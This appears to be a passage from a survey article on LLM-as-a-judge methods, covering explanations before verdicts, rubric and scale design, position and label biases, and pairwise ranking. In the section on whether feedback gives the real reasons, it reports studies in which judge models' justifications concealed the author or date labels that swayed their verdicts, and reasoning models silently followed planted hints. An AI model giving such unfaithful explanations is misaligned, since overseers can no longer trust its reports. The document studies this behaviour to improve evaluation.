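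Feng and colleagues conclude that weaker judges need the explanation on hard pairs, while some of the strongest do as well or better without it. This holds for two weaker judges, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Llama 3.1 8B, and for a strong one, Gemini 2.5 Pro. It doesn't hold for GPT-4o-mini, which was one of the least consistent judges on hard pairs but improved a good deal without the explanation. It also doesn't hold for the two Qwen models, since the smaller one hardly changed without the explanation and the larger one got much worse. Strength seems to be a rough guide at best, so finding out whether a particular judge needs the explanation requires testing that judge.

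More discussion before the verdict doesn't reliably help either. The same study tested a debate, in which several copies of one model argue before they vote. Compared with a single copy, debate raised the share of mismatches from 12.9% to 33.4% for Qwen3-4B on easy pairs, but lowered it from 64.9% to 51.8% for Qwen3-30B on hard pairs.

These results measure consistency, not accuracy, but Feng and colleagues have evidence that the two are related. On the 599 questions with known correct preferences, the judges with more mismatches also made more errors (Spearman's ρ of 0.89). The mismatch rate is therefore a decent way to choose between judges, but a prompt that makes one judge more consistent doesn't necessarily make it more accurate.

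### Accuracy with longer reasoning

The clearest evidence that writing first improves accuracy comes from *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025), which compared three small Qwen3 models with their thinking mode on and off, using the same prompt. When the mode is on, the model writes out its reasoning before its answer. The models judged pairs of responses from RewardBench, a benchmark where one response in each pair is known to be better, and saw every pair in both orders.

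Thinking raised the average accuracy of the largest model, which has 4 billion parameters, by about 10.5 percentage points. Most of the gain came from maths and coding, where accuracy rose from 77.1% to 96.1%, and from difficult chat questions, where it rose from 60.1% to 78.8%. Accuracy rose by 3.5 points on safety questions and by only 1 point on ordinary chat questions.

Maths and coding probably gained so much because a judge often has to work through the problem to tell which of two solutions is right, and that is hard to do in one token. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues also found that GPT-4 accepted fewer wrong maths answers when they told it to solve the problem first.

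The gain from thinking doesn't seem to come from extra computation alone. Jayarao and colleagues also had the non-thinking judge answer several times and combined its verdicts. That tripled the computation and raised the 4B model's average accuracy by about 1 point. Thinking used only 1.8 times the computation.

On the difficult chat questions, thinking corrected 22.5% of the verdicts but turned 4.0% from right to wrong. It did little for the smallest judge, which has 0.6 billion parameters and was too weak for the task. That judge scored below 50% on those questions with or without thinking, which is worse than guessing. On safety questions, the 4B judge was more accurate with a rubric and no thinking (95.3%) than with thinking (87.7%).

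The non-thinking judges in this experiment probably wrote explanations too. On the ordinary chat questions, generating the output took about a sixth of the 4B judge's total computation, far more than writing a single letter takes. If so, the experiment compared a short explanation with a long chain of reasoning that the model had been trained to produce. The results support letting a small judge reason at length, but they are much weaker evidence for asking for a paragraph of feedback.

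### When an explanation makes the score worse

Wang and colleagues found the opposite effect for judges that score one response at a time. As described earlier, a brief explanation narrows the spread of the score probabilities. They also measured its effect on accuracy by checking how often the judge gave the preferred response in a RewardBench pair the higher score. The next table compares these results with those for direct choices between two responses, all using probability-weighted verdicts.

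| Judge | Scoring, explained | Scoring, no explanation | Choosing, explained | Choosing, no explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.4% | 88.0% | 88.6% | 90.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.7% | 79.3% | 74.2% | 68.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 63.8% | 72.1% | 63.9% | 59.1% |
| Prometheus 2 7B | 64.6% | 75.2% | 69.7% | 48.8% |

When scoring, all four judges did better without the explanation, by 6.5 points on average. This was true even of Prometheus 2, which was trained to write feedback first.

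To see how an explanation can hurt, write $x$ for the judge prompt, $f$ for the explanation and $s$ for the score. Over many runs, the probability of a score is

$$p(s \mid x) = \sum_f p(f \mid x)\, p(s \mid x, f)$$

where the sum covers every explanation the judge might write. In a single run, though, the judge writes one explanation, and its score then comes from $p(s \mid x, f)$ for that explanation alone.

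Suppose half of the explanations a judge might write focus on a response's strengths and lead to a 5, while the other half focus on a flaw and lead to a 3, for an average of 4. If a rival response always gets an average of 3.6, the first response should win, but it loses in the half of runs where the judge writes about the flaw. A judge that scores straight away can put half of its probability on 3 and half on 5, and the weighted mean of 4 produces the correct ranking.

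If this is right, the harm should be smaller for people who don't use the probabilities, because they discard the spread anyway. Wang and colleagues found that when they took the single most likely score, dropping the explanation improved accuracy by only 1.4 points on average, and GPT-4o was 1.1 points more accurate with the explanation. So in the common setup, where a program reads one digit, an explanation does little harm and may help a strong judge.

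When choosing between two responses, by contrast, all three small judges did worse without an explanation, and Prometheus 2 fell to about chance. Wang and colleagues think comparing two responses is harder for a small model, so the benefit of reasoning outweighs the lost spread. This result also removes most of the apparent conflict with Jayarao and colleagues, whose small judges were also choosing between two responses and reasoned at greater length.

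Wang and colleagues used 2024 models, with one prompt per setting and one explanation per item. They did not test whether averaging over several explanations would recover the lost information, as the formula suggests it should.

### Whether the feedback gives the real reasons

Feedback can be false, like Prometheus's claim about the man and the pole's shadow, or it can describe the response accurately but not be the reason for the verdict. The second problem is harder to spot because nothing in the text looks wrong.

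One way to test whether a judge's written feedback discloses what influenced its verdict is to add a detail to the prompt that shouldn't matter, then check whether the verdicts change and whether the judge mentions the detail. Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) did this with GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash in *The Silent Judge*. They added a line about each text in 100 pairs of answers to everyday questions and 100 pairs of short stories, such as that a human expert wrote it or that it dates from 1950. Then they swapped the labels within each pair and ran the judge again.

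On the question-and-answer pairs, GPT-4o picked the first answer 72% of the time when that answer was labeled 2025 and the other 1950. With the dates swapped, it picked the first answer 42% of the time. The texts were the same both times, so the labels must have changed about 30 of the 100 verdicts, and possibly more, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. Gemini's choices moved by 16 points on the same test. Author labels also affected Gemini, which picked the first story 83% of the time when that story was labeled as written by a human and the other as written by a language model, and 61% of the time with the labels swapped. Some of the other shifts were only 3 or 4 points, which is too small to mean much with 100 pairs.

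Not one of the judges' justifications mentioned a label. They talked about clarity, fluency and completeness.

One defence of the judges for leaving the dates out of their justifications is that they were asked why the chosen response was better, not what had influenced them. A weaker defence is that an answer from 1950 might well be out of date, because the date would then have been a reason for the verdict and the justification should have included it.

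A bigger limitation is that the output format put the choice before the reason. The experiment therefore illustrates the claim that feedback written after a verdict can only defend it, but doesn't test whether feedback written first would be more honest. There is reason to doubt that it would be. Marioriyad and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Turpin and colleagues in which models reasoned before answering questions. When something in the prompt pushed the models towards a particular answer, their reasoning justified that answer without mentioning the push. A later study of models trained to reason found that they often followed a planted hint and rarely acknowledged it.

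If a label can slant the reasoning, putting the reasoning first won't remove the bias. The score will simply inherit it.

### Fixing the evidence before the preference

Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, tested a stricter version of feedback first. The judge compares two summaries of a document in three steps:

1. It writes notes on the accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency of each summary, and supports every note with a quotation. It may not state a preference, and it can't edit the notes later.
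2. It scores each summary from 0 to 5 on each criterion, using only the notes.
3. It adds up the scores to get a verdict.

They compared this with two other prompts. The plain one asked for a verdict and then a short explanation, and the other also named the four criteria. The judges were five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In most of the tests, the same language model had written both summaries, so they were similar in quality. Two people checked 100 of the pairs, and one called 94 of them ties while the other called 92 ties.

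The labels attributed summary 1 to a language model and summary 2 to an older extraction program. With the plain prompt and no labels, Gemma 2 9B chose summary 1 in 540 of 1,000 pairs and summary 2 in the other 460, never declaring a tie. With the labels, it chose summary 1 in all 1,000. The prompt that named the criteria produced 840 ties without labels and 215 with them. The labels made little difference with the evidence-first prompt, which produced 937 ties without them and 925 with them.

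The judges weren't simply trusting the labels, however. When the researchers swapped them, Gemma with the plain prompt still chose summary 1 in 800 cases. Adding labels clearly changed its verdicts, but a simple preference for text by language models doesn't explain how.

The evidence-first prompt also made verdicts more stable in two other tests. In one, the judges saw false author labels, gave a verdict and then saw the true labels. They changed 76% to 85% of their verdicts with the plain prompt and 5% to 22% with the evidence-first prompt. In the other, the researchers padded one of the summaries with redundant text. This moved 4% to 11% of verdicts towards the padded summary with the plain prompt, 9% to 14% with a prompt that named the criteria, and 2% or less with the evidence-first prompt. The padding result is probably more useful, because a response's length can't be left out of a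 judge prompt the way an author label can.

A program that always printed "Tie" would pass every one of these tests. The evidence-first judges declared ties on 82% to 94% of the unlabelled pairs. Those verdicts were mostly correct, since the summaries were about equal in quality, but coarse scoring may have produced some of the ties. If two summaries both get 4 on all four criteria, they both total 16, even if one is slightly better. Tapwal and colleagues don't show that the method can detect such small differences.

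It is also unclear which part of the method makes a judge harder to sway. The evidence-first prompt changes the order, requires quotations and replaces an overall choice with eight separate scores, and any of these changes might be responsible.

### Judges that already reason before they answer

Many current models reason before they write a visible answer, whether or not the prompt asks them to. Asking such a judge for feedback first is different from what it was in 2023, because the judge may already have reached a score in its reasoning before it writes the feedback. The feedback may then only justify that score, even though it appears before the score in the output.

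The experiment by Feng and colleagues included two judges of this kind. Without the written explanation, Gemini 2.5 Pro's mismatch rate rose from 7.2% to 8.2% on easy pairs and fell from 25.0% to 24.4% on hard ones. DeepSeek-R1's rose from 11.5% to 14.2% on easy pairs and from 39.6% to 41.3% on hard ones. These changes are much smaller than Qwen3-30B's, but DeepSeek-R1's change on easy pairs is probably real, because two other judges' mismatch rates had standard deviations below 0.3 percentage points across ten runs each. A visible explanation may therefore still make these judges slightly more consistent, although nobody has shown that it makes them more accurate.

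Feng and colleagues found that the verdicts of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, became more consistent when they raised its reasoning effort from low to high, but they describe the gain as minor.

The better reason to ask a reasoning judge for feedback is that people can check it. The reasoning itself may be very long, and a provider may not show it. Checking a claim in the feedback is useful even if that claim didn't decide the score, because a false claim is a good reason to distrust the verdict.

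Checking the feedback won't reveal an influence that the feedback doesn't mention, though. If a team worries that its judge favours text by human experts, it can test this by changing the author label on the same text and running the judge again.

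## How the rubric, the scale and the score labels move a score

A judge may show position bias even when it scores only one response. A rubric with five score descriptions is also a multiple-choice list, and the judge may favour a description because of its place in that list.

If a judge gives 40% of responses a 5 and "Score 5" is always the last line of the rubric, you can't tell from the scores alone whether the responses are good or the judge favours the last line.

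### Ten orders for five scores

Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, told these explanations apart by rearranging the lines. They used the Prometheus template, and each description kept its own number, so "Score 3" might come first. For a five-point rubric they used ten orders:

| Forward | Reverse |
|---|---|
| 1 2 3 4 5 | 5 4 3 2 1 |
| 2 3 4 5 1 | 4 3 2 1 5 |
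| 3 4 5 1 2 | 3 2 1 5 4 |
| 4 5 1 2 3 | 2 1 5 4 3 |
| 5 1 2 3 4 | 1 5 4 3 2 |

Each score appears in each position exactly twice across the ten orders. If a judge gives a response a 4 in all ten orders, it chooses each position twice. A judge with no position bias will therefore choose each position 20% of the time, however good the responses are.

The judges were six open-weight models, and the material came from four datasets. Two of these, SummEval (news summaries) and HANNA (stories), have human ratings. The table shows how often each judge chose the first and last places on SummEval. It also shows how much more closely a judge's scores correlated with human ratings when the researchers averaged them over the ten orders rather than over ten runs of the usual order.

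| Judge | First place | Last place | Gain in correlation, summaries | Gain in correlation, stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 27.8% | 16.8% | 0.083 | 0.075 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.3% | 21.1% | 0.018 | 0.021 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 20.9% | 23.7% | 0.050 | −0.009 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 18.4% | 22.9% | 0.011 | 0.076 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 21.6% | 24.3% | 0.035 | −0.004 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 11.5% | 31.4% | 0.027 | 0.070 |

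The direction of the bias depends on the model. Gemma-3-27B chose the score listed last almost three times as often as the one listed first, while GPT-OSS-20B favoured the first and GPT-OSS-120B had almost no preference. Rubrics usually list score 1 first and score 5 last, so the same rubric probably raises Gemma-3-27B's scores and lowers GPT-OSS-20B's.

Xu and colleagues also fitted a model in which the pull of each line is a sum of three terms:

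$$u_{i\ell s} = \gamma_{i\ell} + \beta_\ell + \alpha_s$$

Here $\gamma_{i\ell}$ is how well score $\ell$ fits response $i$, $\beta_\ell$ is the judge's general preference for that score, and $\alpha_s$ is its preference for place $s$. The probability of choosing a line is proportional to $e^u$. Rotating the scores makes it possible to separate $\beta$ from $\alpha$, which can't be done with a fixed order because each score always has the same place. The place preferences had a standard deviation of 0.72 for Gemma-3-27B and only 0.15 for GPT-OSS-120B. For Gemma, a difference of one standard deviation about doubles the odds of choosing a line ($e^{0.72} \approx 2.05$).

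Raising the temperature did not change the bias, and more reasoning effort did not remove it. Telling the judge to ignore the order reduced the place preferences by only 1%, and writing the rubric as prose instead of a list increased them by 21%. The best fix within a single prompt was to add worked reference points for both ends of the scale, which reduced the place preferences by a third.

### Averaging over several orders

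Averaging over the ten orders cancels the place preferences by design, but it doesn't always bring the scores closer to people's, probably because a constant shift in the scores doesn't change their correlation with people's scores. A place preference lowers the correlation only by distorting the differences between responses, for example by turning both a 4 and a 5 into a 5. Averaging also doesn't remove the judge's other errors, which don't depend on the order.

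Xu and colleagues conclude that averaging over orders improves agreement with people only for strongly biased judges. Their results better support the weaker claim that it helps mainly those judges. GPT-OSS-20B gained the most on summaries and was one of the three judges with large gains on stories, but Gemma-3-27B, the most biased judge, gained less on summaries than Qwen3.5-9B. Even GPT-OSS-120B had a small gain on summaries that is unlikely to be due to chance.

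Exact balance matters little. Ten random orders did about as well as the ten balanced ones, with no detectable difference in 10 of 12 comparisons. Averaging helps when the prompts lead to different errors. Repeating the usual order ten times at temperature zero achieved only 8% of the gain, because the runs were nearly identical, while three of the balanced orders achieved 70% and five achieved 87%. Three to five random orders should therefore be enough for most purposes, though they require three to five times as many judge calls as a single order.

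The order of the rubric can also change which response scores highest. In three of the datasets, Xu and colleagues used the judge's scores to rank four models' responses to each prompt. On 15% to 41% of prompts, depending on the judge and the dataset, the response ranked first under the usual order was not the one ranked first when scores were averaged over ten orders. The range was 21% to 38% for GPT-OSS-120B, even though that judge barely favours any place in the order. Its scores for individual responses must change with the order in ways that cancel out on average.

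Some of these changes probably only break ties. At temperature zero, the usual order gives nearly whole-number scores, so two of the four responses often tie for the top score, and averaging over ten orders usually separates them. Breaking a tie is less alarming than reversing a clear preference, but the usual order still often gives no real basis for picking a winner.

### Score labels and the score on the reference answer

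Li, Dou and colleagues (2025, *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*) were grading a financial assistant when they noticed that adding one example of a 4-point response to the judge prompt shifted the scores of unrelated responses. This led them to test several parts of the prompt that people rarely think about.

Their starting point was the Prometheus template with scores from 1 to 5 in ascending order and no reference answer. They then reversed the order of the scores, shuffled it, replaced the numerals with letters (E to A) or Roman numerals (i to v), or added a reference answer marked as a 5. This table shows the share of scores that changed on BiGGen Bench, a set of 2,780 responses with human ratings:

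| Judge | Reversed | Shuffled | Letters | Roman numerals | Reference answer added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 23.6% | 22.6% | 18.2% | 16.5% | 45.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 24.2% | 30.9% | 19.9% | 19.5% | 39.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 28.6% | 26.1% | 25.1% | 28.9% | 37.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 46.2% | 34.9% | 30.5% | 33.0% | 36.5% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 31.0% | 28.0% | 25.4% | 21.8% | 35.4% |

Most of the changes were small. Reversing the rubric changed GPT-4o's scores by 0.29 points on average. Only 23.6% of the scores changed, so those that did moved by about 1.2 points on average.

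The table also overstates the effect of the layout, because it has no column for running the same prompt twice. Some unknown share of the 16.5% for Roman numerals surely comes from results that differ between identical runs, even though the researchers set the temperature to zero.

Changing the order of the rubric sometimes brought scores closer to human ratings. Reversing it raised GPT-4o's rank correlation with human ratings on BiGGen Bench from 0.567 to 0.584, and shuffling it raised the correlation to 0.595. For Qwen3-8B, reversing raised the correlation from 0.509 to 0.522, but shuffling lowered it to 0.483. Li, Dou and colleagues recommend unconventional layouts, such as descending scores or letter grades, and advise against shuffled ones. The evidence for this advice is thin, because the differences are small and vary in direction from judge to judge, and shuffling helped GPT-4o on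 both datasets with human ratings. A team that wants to use letters should test them on its own judge.

Adding a reference answer that deserved a 5 changed more scores than any other edit for four of the five judges in the table. It also gave some of the best agreement with human ratings, in line with the earlier results for Prometheus, so the share of scores an edit changes is a poor measure of the harm it does.

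Li, Dou and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write reference answers to match the descriptions of scores 1 to 4, with one model checking the other's work. When the prompt contained a reference marked 2, for instance, DeepSeek-V3 and both Qwen judges tended to give other responses a similar score, but a reference marked 5 didn't have this effect.

One possible explanation is that the judge can treat a top answer as a standard and count the ways a response falls short of it. A mediocre answer is less useful because a response that differs from it could be better or worse. But the 5s came with the benchmarks and the other answers were written for the experiment, so the source of the answers may also have affected the results. Either way, a prompt with a single reference answer should use a top-scoring one.

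### A shift in level or a change in ranking

When a new format changes a judge's scores, the scores may all move together, or the ranking of the responses may change. The example below shows three responses, A, B and C, scored with one rubric and then with two rewrites of it. The pass mark is 3.

| Rubric | A | B | C | Average | Winner | Number that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 | 3 | 2 | 3 | A | 2 |
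| Rewrite with a shift in level | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | A | 1 |
| Rewrite with a change in ranking | 3 | 4 | 2 | 3 | B | 2 |

If a change to the prompt raises or lowers all scores by the same amount, the best response still ranks first, but the scores can't be reliably compared with last month's average or a fixed pass mark. If the change alters the ranking, the wrong response can come first even when the average stays the same.

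Both rewrites changed at least two of the three scores, so counting the changed scores wouldn't distinguish them. A rank correlation would detect only the change in ranking.

In *Presentation Sensitivity in Typed Decision Models for Subjective Text Evaluation*, Agrawal and Mamidi (2026) measured level and ranking separately. They tested three decision models (Jev, Clef Flash and Perplexity Decider), which return probabilities for a fixed set of answers and write no text. The models rated 1,500 edited headlines for humour, 1,500 chat responses for helpfulness and 1,500 summaries for relevance. They scored each text using the standard rubric of four or five levels, a three-level version, a seven-level version and a version with the standard levels reversed. The researchers converted all the scores to a range from 0 to 100.

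The seven-level rubric lowered Jev's humour scores by 7.6 points on average, and the three-level rubric raised its relevance scores by 5.9 points. Running an identical prompt again moved Jev's scores by only about 1 point, so these shifts were not chance. Jev's rankings hardly changed, with rank correlations of 0.963 to 0.996 between its scores under the standard rubric and those under the others. Clef Flash's rankings changed more on relevance, with correlations of 0.903 to 0.938.

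The wording of the levels changed along with their number, so the number may not be the cause. A shift in scores isn't always a mistake. Jev's lower humour scores were closer to the scores people gave, and its average error fell by 5.4 points.

The difficulty of the ranking may explain why these rank correlations were high even though Xu and colleagues found that the order of the rubric often changed the winner. The models and edits also differed. A set of 1,500 texts contains many pairs that differ a lot in quality, and any sensible judge will order those the same way each time. Four responses to the same prompt can be much closer in quality. A rank correlation of 0.97 over a large, varied set is good evidence that the judge can sort good from bad, but it doesn't guarantee that the judge will pick the same winner from a few responses of similar quality.

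### How wide the scale should be

*Same Judgement, Different Scores* (2026) points out that researchers often treat scores from different scales as equivalent after rescaling them, so that an 8 out of 10 becomes a 4 out of 5. This is safe only if the judge uses both scales in the same way.

In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had 12 graduate students and six LLM judges rate the same 150 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. The items came from six benchmarks, 25 from each, covering tasks such as spotting toxic text and rating summaries. Both the students and the LLMs could give fractional scores.

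They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), which reaches 1 only if the two sets of scores are identical. In the earlier example of a judge that scored every answer one point lower than people did, the ICC is 0.77, although Spearman's ρ is 1.

The next table compares the average human score with the average judge score on each scale. The last two columns show how reliable each group's average was, based on how well its members agreed.

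| Scale | People with judges | People among themselves | Judges among themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.853 | 0.957 | 0.944 |
| 0–10 | 0.805 | 0.941 | 0.950 |
| 0–100 | 0.840 | 0.953 | 0.947 |

Overall, LLM judges agreed with people most on the 0–5 scale and least on 0–10, with 0–5 only slightly ahead of 0–100. The 0–100 scale did best for judging whether two sentences mean the same thing, and 0–10 did best on MT-Bench, but with only 25 items per benchmark, these results are weak evidence.

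The weak result for 0–10 may be due more to the human raters than to the judges. The judges agreed with one another slightly better on that scale than on the others, while the people agreed with one another least. Most of the drop in agreement came from the six male raters. Their agreement with one another fell from 0.904 on 0–5 to 0.836 on 0–10, and their agreement with the judges from 0.839 to 0.751. The six female raters agreed with one another equally well on both scales, and their agreement with the judges fell only from 0.831 to 0.805. With a different twelve raters, another scale might well have had the weakest result.

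An older study seems to reach the opposite conclusion. In *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024) had a 2023 version of GPT-4 rate the summaries in SummEval. They compared its scores with expert ratings using Kendall's τ, a rank correlation based on how many pairs of items are in the same order in both sets of scores. The correlation was 0.339 for whole numbers from 1 to 5, 0.428 for 1 to 10 and 0.383 for 1 to 100.

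The 2024 study by Stureborg and colleagues measured ranking, so a shift in the overall level of the scores did not affect its results, while the 2026 study by Li, Zhao and colleagues measured absolute agreement. The expert ratings in the 2024 study were on a 1–5 scale whatever scale GPT-4 used, but the human raters in the 2026 study gave new scores on each scale.

Whether scores must be whole numbers probably matters most. On a 1–5 scale without fractions, many summaries tie, and a 1–10 scale can separate some of them. When Stureborg and colleagues let GPT-4 use thirds of a point on the 1–5 scale, τ rose from 0.339 to 0.413, closing most of the gap to the 1–10 scale. Li, Zhao and colleagues allowed fractions on every scale, so a wider scale had no such advantage.

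A 1–10 scale can help if the judge must give whole numbers and only the ranking matters. A short scale is better if the scores must match the level of people's scores. Averaging several runs on a short scale also breaks ties, and it raised τ for the 1–5 scale from 0.339 to 0.397.

Very wide scales offer less detail than they appear to. On the 1–100 scale, the GPT judges mostly gave scores between 70 and 100 and almost never scored below 60. Like people, they favoured round numbers, such as 90 and 95.

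*Exploring the Effects of Alignment on Numerical Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) links this overuse of certain numbers to alignment, the training that makes a raw language model follow instructions and suit people's preferences. The overuse was weaker or absent before that training. Changing the score range reduced it and sometimes improved the correlation with human ratings. Judges that overused certain numbers more were also less accurate, so the paper suggests that teams without human scores could choose the judge that does this least. That seems risky on a set of uniformly good responses, where a judge that gives mostly 5s may be right.

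The number of levels also affects how much a judge favours a particular position in the rubric. Xu and colleagues repeated their test with two, three, five and nine levels. They measured the bias with Cramér's V, which is 0 for a judge that chooses every position equally often and 1 for one that always chooses the same position. Five of the six judges were least biased with three or five levels. For Gemma-3-27B, V was 0.066 with three levels, 0.114 with five and 0.220 with nine.

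### Several criteria in one prompt

The Prometheus template covers one criterion at a time. Asking for all the scores at once takes fewer calls to the judge, but each score may then depend on the ones the judge has already written.

When an LLM judge gives several scores in one output, the earlier scores can influence the later ones. Stureborg and colleagues call this anchoring. They had GPT-4 score each summary for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance, in that order and in a single output. GPT-4's coherence and consistency scores had a correlation of 0.979, compared with 0.315 for the human scores. A summary can read smoothly and still misstate the article, so these two scores should often differ.

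Anchoring may not be the whole explanation. Human graders are prone to a halo effect, where a good overall impression raises every score, and a judge might do the same even if it scored each criterion in a separate prompt. Comparing GPT-4 with people doesn't separate the two effects, so a better test is to change a criterion's place in the scoring order. GPT-3.5's τ with the expert ratings for coherence was 0.400 when it scored coherence first, and 0.359 or 0.368 when it scored it third or fourth. This suggests anchoring, but the effect is modest.

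Newer judges seem to show much less of this. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) measured the halo effect in 12 judges that scored essays. Its measure was the correlation that remains between a judge's scores for different traits after allowing for real differences between essays. This averaged 0.264 and ranged from 0.15 to 0.49. Human graders with a strong halo effect scored 0.26, so the average judge was about as bad, and some were much worse. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 0.979, which doesn't allow for real differences in quality.

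The order of the criteria still matters. When Xu and colleagues rotated the criteria in a prompt that asked only for scores, the order had a statistically significant effect in 58 of 60 tests. The gap between the positions where a criterion received its highest and lowest scores averaged 0.21 to 0.53 points on a five-point scale, depending on the judge and the dataset, and was 0.80 points at most. For example, Qwen3.5-9B scored stories 0.52 points above its average for engagement when that criterion came first and 0.25 points below when it came fourth. Averaging over different orders improved agreement with people in only half of the cases, much as it did for the order of the scores.

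### One criterion at a time or the whole rubric

The obvious way to prevent anchoring is to use a separate prompt for each criterion. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared this with using a single prompt that contains the whole rubric and asks for a verdict on every criterion. They tested three inexpensive current models on nine human-labeled datasets, including essays, chat responses and chemistry answers. This gave 27 comparisons of accuracy, measured as how often the verdicts matched the human labels.

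Accuracy was about the same in 16 of the 27 comparisons, meaning that any difference was probably under 5 percentage points. Seven were inconclusive. Of the four that showed a clear difference, two favoured the whole rubric and two favoured separate prompts, so separate prompts had no general advantage.

Both gains from the whole rubric came on essays by people learning English, where accuracy rose by 5.9 points for GPT-5.6 Luna and 6.1 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. With separate prompts, Luna's accuracy was only 14%, because its scores averaged 1.28 levels below the human ones. With the whole rubric they averaged 1.05 levels below, so at least part of its gain came from scoring higher overall. Luna's accuracy rose by 17 points on syntax but fell by 12 on cohesion.

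Rao and Callison-Burch also repeated the whole-rubric prompts for about a tenth of the responses, a check that many studies of judge prompts leave out. The next table shows how many verdicts changed between the two methods, how many changed when the whole-rubric prompts were repeated, and how much more the separate prompts cost.

| Judge | Changed between methods | Changed on a repeat | Cost of separate prompts |
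|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 24.3% | 13.8% | 1.82 times |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 11.6% | 7.4% | 1.79 times |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 22.6% | 12.1% | 1.23 times |

Without the repeat, the choice of method would seem to have changed almost a quarter of Luna's verdicts. More than half of that is disagreement between the first run and the repeat. The same is true of the other two judges.

Using a separate prompt for each criterion took about five times as many requests as putting all the criteria in one prompt, but cost less than twice as much. Most of the cost comes from the text the judge writes, and the judge has to assess every criterion either way.

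These results weaken the case for separate prompts, at least for judges that, like these, reason before they answer. They don't rule out a halo effect, because accuracy doesn't measure it. A judge could make the same number of mistakes with both methods, but when it reads the whole rubric, those mistakes could fall on all the criteria of the same response. Someone who wants to know which part of a response is weak might still pay for separate prompts.

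Both methods are more informative than a single overall score. *Autorubric* (2026), which describes the software Rao and Callison-Burch used, gives an example in which a judge caught 70% of cases of brevity but only 14% of cases of verbosity, a difference that an overall score would have hidden.

*LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026), however, found that models agreed with people better on one overall score for an essay than on separate traits such as vocabulary and grammar. For the traits, short prompts built from keywords generally worked better than long guidelines. The paper suggests that long descriptions give the judge too many constraints at once and push it towards overly strict scores. Because a more detailed rubric is not always better, it is worth testing against a short version on responses that people have already scored.

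## Choosing between two answers and scoring one: what each measures

Changing a rubric's layout can raise or lower all of a judge's scores together. Asking the judge which of two responses is better avoids this problem because the judge gives no scores, but a choice also measures something different from a score.

Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, write the two protocols as functions. For a question $x$ and responses $y$, $y_a$ and $y_b$:

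$$R_{score}(x, y) \rightarrow \{1, 2, \dots, 7\} \qquad R_{pair}(x, y_a, y_b) \rightarrow \{y_a, y_b, \text{tie}\}$$

A score can show that a response is bad, but a choice shows only how it compares with another response. If both responses give dangerous medical advice, the judge still picks a winner or declares a tie. A choice also doesn't show how much better the winner is, so a model can win 100% of its comparisons whether its answers are slightly better or far better. A win rate therefore measures how consistently the judge prefers one model, while a gap between average scores measures how large the difference is.

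Responses of different quality can receive the same score because the scale has few levels. Scores can also drift, since the judge grades each response in a separate call and a 4 in one call may not mean the same as a 4 in another. *From Weights to Words* (2026) describes pairwise judging as more robust to drift because each comparison is self-contained.

Scores always produce a consistent order. If A scores higher than B and B scores higher than C, then A scores higher than C. Wang and colleagues point out that this holds for any method that independently reduces each response to a single number. Pairwise choices don't guarantee a consistent order, because a judge can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

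The two protocols can also disagree about the same pair. *TrustJudge* (2025) counts it as an inconsistency if the response with the higher score doesn't win, or if two responses with equal scores don't tie. The first is a contradiction, but the second may not be, because a judge that gives both responses a 4 may still find one better by less than a point.

### What it costs to compare n responses

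| Method | Judge calls | 4 responses | 20 responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score each response | n | 4 | 20 |
| Compare each with a separate baseline response | n | 4 | 20 |
| Compare every pair once | n(n − 1)/2 | 6 | 190 |
| Compare every pair in both orders | n(n − 1) | 12 | 380 |

Each pairwise call is also longer, because the prompt contains two responses. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had judges pick the best of four responses. With GPT-4.1-mini, comparing all six pairs used 2.4 times as many tokens as scoring the responses. With GPT-5, it used 2.1 times as many.

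Pairwise ranking doesn't always require comparing every pair. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, used an idea from chess tournaments to match each new model with opponents near its estimated level. On a leaderboard of 20 models, a new model faces 5 opponents instead of 19, and the rankings agreed with human votes almost as well as those from a full tournament.

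### How wins become a ranking

Suppose a judge compares three responses, A, B and C, 15 times per pair. A beats B 10–5, B beats C 10–5 and A beats C 12–3. The simplest way to rank the responses is by win rate, the share of comparisons each one wins. A wins 22 of 30 (73%), B wins 15 (50%) and C wins 8 (27%).

The trouble with win rates is that they depend on the opponents. A's win rate is 67% against B and 80% against C, so two responses that faced different opponents aren't comparable. The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, deals with this by giving each response a strength $\theta$ and assuming that

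$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \theta_j)}}$$

A program then finds the strengths that make the observed results most likely. Here the fit is exact. A beats B at odds of 2 to 1, so their strengths differ by ln 2, or about 0.69. B and C differ by the same amount. The gap between A and C is therefore 1.39, which gives odds of 4 to 1 and matches the observed 12–3 result. If we set C's strength to 0, B's is 0.69 and A's is 1.39.

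If the judge had never compared A with C, the model would still predict odds of 4 to 1 from the other two pairs. But adding 10 to every strength changes none of the predictions, so the strengths are only relative and don't show whether even the best response is good.

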